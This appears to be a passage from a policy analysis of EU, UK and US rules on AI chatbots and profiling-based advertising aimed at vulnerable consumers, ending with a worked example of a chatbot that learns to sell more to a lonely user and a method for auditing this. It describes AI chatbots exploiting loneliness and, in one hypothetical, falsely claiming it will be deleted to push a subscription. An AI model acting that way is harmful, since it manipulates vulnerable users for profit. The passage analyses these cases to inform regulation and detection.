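The proposal has rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, for example by shopping for them. These rules address a different problem from that of a chatbot selling things to the person it is talking to.

### The gap in the advertising rule

Article 12 of the proposal would ban advertising based on profiling when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or when it uses what EU law calls special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

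The Commission had considered going further. Its 2025 consultation asked about advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported. The preferred option in its impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that accompanies a proposal, included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 omits this ban.

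The difference matters for adults, because many of the things that make a person easier to influence don't belong to a special category.

| What the company uses to target an adult | Special category of data? |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis of gambling disorder | Yes, because it concerns health |
| A prediction that the person has gambling disorder | Probably, since the EU's top court has held that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly can count |
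| Debts | No |
| Loneliness or a recent break-up | Usually not |
| An unusually strong response to offers after 11 p.m. | No |

Article 12 would therefore work best against companies that explicitly record a person's vulnerability, as some do. *Eine verpasste Chance* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that journalists at the German news site netzpolitik.org had found "gambling addiction" among the categories into which the advertising industry sorts people. A system that learned who responds to casino advertisements could reach many of the same people without such a category.

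Article 13, on personalised pricing, does cover vulnerable adults. It would ban profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Under Articles 12 and 13, companies wouldn't have to process additional personal data to find out.

About 14% of the pupils listed as heavy spenders in the Austrian survey had probable gaming disorder, which shows how high that threshold could be. Suppose a company charged higher prices to 85 adults on a similar list. It could be almost certain that some of them had the disorder without being reasonably certain about any one of them. If it never measured gaming disorder, it could say that it didn't know whether anyone had it.

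A regulator might reply that the company should have known. It could also cite Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines compliance with the digital-fairness rules. Article 29 might apply to a company that deleted its vulnerability labels to avoid responsibility, but it applies less clearly to one that never had such labels. A company that studied whether its prices harmed vulnerable customers could gain the knowledge that brings it under the ban, while a competitor that did no such study would not be covered.

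### The case for a narrow rule

A serious argument for a high threshold is that a company would have to work out who is lonely or in debt before it could avoid showing them an advertisement. It might collect more data on people's moods and bank balances than it does now, and a list made to protect people would be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them. The rule that companies needn't process extra data avoids this.

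A broad ban would also be hard to apply. A singles' club that advertises to lonely people is responding to a need, and so is a charity that advertises to people in debt. A company would have to guess where a regulator would draw the line between responding to a need and exploiting it.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with corporate members, argues that rules based on categories of vulnerability would create legal uncertainty and overlap with data-protection law and the Digital Services Act. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others likewise told the Commission that existing law deals with these harms.

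The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), published two weeks before the proposal, found gaps in EU law. It also found that the Digital Services Act had not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures stop their advertising systems from harming users.

A duty to screen out every vulnerable person could lead companies to collect more personal data, but this is much less of a concern with a ban on exploiting data they already have. If a customer has told a chatbot about their debts, the company can stop using those messages to choose advertisements without collecting anything more.

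Lawmakers could also avoid dividing people into vulnerable and ordinary consumers. The consumer group BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends redefining the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, proposes treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of a company's professional duties. Both approaches would give more weight to what a company does and less to what it knows about each customer, but it would still be difficult to tell persuasion from exploitation.

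### Loot boxes and paid progress

Rules on game features avoid the problem of identifying vulnerable adults, because they apply to a product whoever buys it. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, sets out what the proposal would require:

| | All players | Players under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes | Games must show the odds and offer an off switch | Banned |
| Virtual currency | Games must show prices in real money | Off unless a parent approves |
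| Paying to win or progress | No ban | Banned |

The rules for minors would apply if a game is directed at them or the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18. The ban on paying to progress covers paying to get past artificial difficulty walls, and would probably also cover paid keys to the gates in the puzzle games.

The industry's main complaint is about which games count as directed at children. Age ratings can serve as evidence, and two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, say that in practice every game rated below 18 would count. Since June 2026, the European ratings body PEGI has rated games with paid random items, such as loot boxes, at least 16. On the trade bodies' reading, the ban would cover a 16-rated game with loot boxes, so its publisher would need an 18 rating to keep selling loot boxes. The two bodies call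 the restrictions "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", as Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reports.

An adult with a gambling problem would see the odds and have an off switch. The odds may not help much, since heavy spenders in the Japanese puzzle game seemed to enjoy opening boxes regardless of what was inside. The game rules cover what players buy and do not directly restrict how a company chooses their opponents or adjusts difficulty. To challenge those methods, a player would have to rely on Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices.

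Britain has relied on the games industry to regulate itself. In 2022, the government decided not to extend gambling law to loot boxes, and asked companies to keep them from under-18s unless a parent approved. On 4 December 2026, it told the industry to tighten its protections for children. This is political pressure over the sale of loot boxes rather than profiling.

Britain's general consumer law may apply more broadly. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, people can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, and the competition regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices.

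### The EU's bans on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that violate them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

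These bans apply whether or not the company knows that a particular person is vulnerable, unlike the pricing rule in the Digital Fairness Act. They cover systems that distort people's behaviour, whether that is the objective or only the effect. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the Commission acknowledges that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did.

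A purely psychological susceptibility, such as impulsiveness or a craving for approval, doesn't fit Article 5(1)(b) well, because the vulnerability must stem from the person's age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Under the guidelines, temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as such a situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

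However, that requires a manipulative technique, such as a chatbot falsely telling a lonely man that it will be deleted unless he subscribes. The case is much less clear if the chatbot truthfully describes a subscription when he is most likely to buy, even if the company makes the same amount of money.

The harm must also be significant. One unwanted €10 purchase is unlikely to qualify, although small losses can add up over months. An authority would have to total one person's purchases and show that the system had caused enough of them to amount to significant harm.

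### Data-protection limits on inference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies earlier, when a company analyses personal data. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their preferences and behaviour. Predicting how someone will respond to an offer fits this definition, even if the company never labels that person vulnerable. UK law has kept much the same rules.

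A company needs a legal basis for profiling, such as consent or its "legitimate interests". It must process data fairly and tell people what it uses the data for. It normally needs explicit consent to use special categories of data. People can ask for a copy of their data, and if they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European regulators say in their guidance that targeted advertising usually doesn't have such effects but can have them when it uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. They give the example of repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

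These protections depend heavily on people understanding what they have agreed to. The Court of Appeal ruled in the Sky Betting and Gaming case that consent could stand regardless of the customer's state of mind, though the Supreme Court may revisit that. A right to object is little use to someone who doesn't know that a chatbot has learned when they tend to buy. If they asked for their data, they might get every message they had sent but no record of what the chatbot had learned.

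### American rules on companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if they might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. New York also requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind all users that the companion isn't human.

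Neither law stops a company from learning which adults are easiest to influence. An early version of the California bill came closer by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair business practices of any kind. It has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small losses to many people can count as substantial. This test doesn't require a label or a vulnerable group, so it might suit covert targeting better than the chatbot laws, but the FTC would still need evidence of the injury.

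### A chatbot that sells to a lonely user

Suppose a 34-year-old woman in the EU talks to a chatbot most evenings. It sometimes recommends products, and its developer trains it on whether people buy them. Without a recommendation, her chance of buying a product is 2%. A recommendation raises it to 3% on ordinary evenings and to 12% on evenings when she is lonely. The chatbot learns to make more recommendations when her messages resemble those of lonely people. Its descriptions are accurate and its prices are the same for everyone. The company's database doesn't contain the word "lonely", because the pattern exists only in the numbers inside the neural network.

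| Rule | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Possibly, if a regulator can show that the design manipulates her or materially distorts her choices |
| Article 12 | Probably not, since she is an adult and loneliness is not usually health data |
| Article 13 | No, because the price isn't personal |
| Article 17 | Possibly, but it would mostly give her an off switch |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only if the timing counts as a manipulative technique and the harm is significant |
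| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No, according to the Commission's guidelines |
| GDPR | Yes, but the profiling may be legal if the company has a valid basis for it |
| California and New York chatbot laws | Their rules wouldn't stop these sales even if she lived there |

Small changes to the facts would make the legal case stronger. If the chatbot had pretended to be hurt when she declined, the case under Article 10 and under the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques would be much stronger. If it had learned to sell to her when she worried about her debts, Article 5(1)(b) could apply, provided the harm was significant. If she had told it that she was being treated for depression and it had used this to choose an advertisement, Article 12 would probably apply.

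The company might not know that any of this was happening, because average sales would show only that the recommendations worked.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor would need the company's experiment logs to find the pattern. The logs should show which users got a recommendation, which similar users didn't, and whether the software chose between them at random. Without random selection, the auditor couldn't isolate the effect of a recommendation. The auditor would also need to know which outcomes the company used to train the chatbot and to choose between versions of it.

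The auditor couldn't tell from the logs who was lonely, but could ask a sample of volunteers how lonely they felt at the start of a conversation, before the software randomized whether to recommend anything. Neither the chatbot nor the company's marketing staff should ever have access to the answers. This requires some sensitive data, but far less than screening every customer would.

With one conversation per person and effects as large as in the example, an auditor would need about 170 people in each of four groups (lonely and not lonely, with and without a recommendation) to have an 80% chance of detecting that lonely people respond more. If a recommendation raised lonely people's chance of buying to only 4%, the auditor would need about 8,400 people in each group. A company with millions of users could easily run such a test, but an outside researcher probably couldn't.

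Regulators and researchers can get some of this information. The FTC can order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of wrongdoing, and in September 2025 it asked seven companies how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data, but only from very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated. Neither power helps much if a company hasn't kept its logs or never withheld recommendations from some users for comparison.

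Even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't prove that the company had exploited anyone. If the chatbot had recommended an evening class, lonely people might have had good reason to buy it more often. The auditor would also need to compare refunds, complaints and later regret between the groups.
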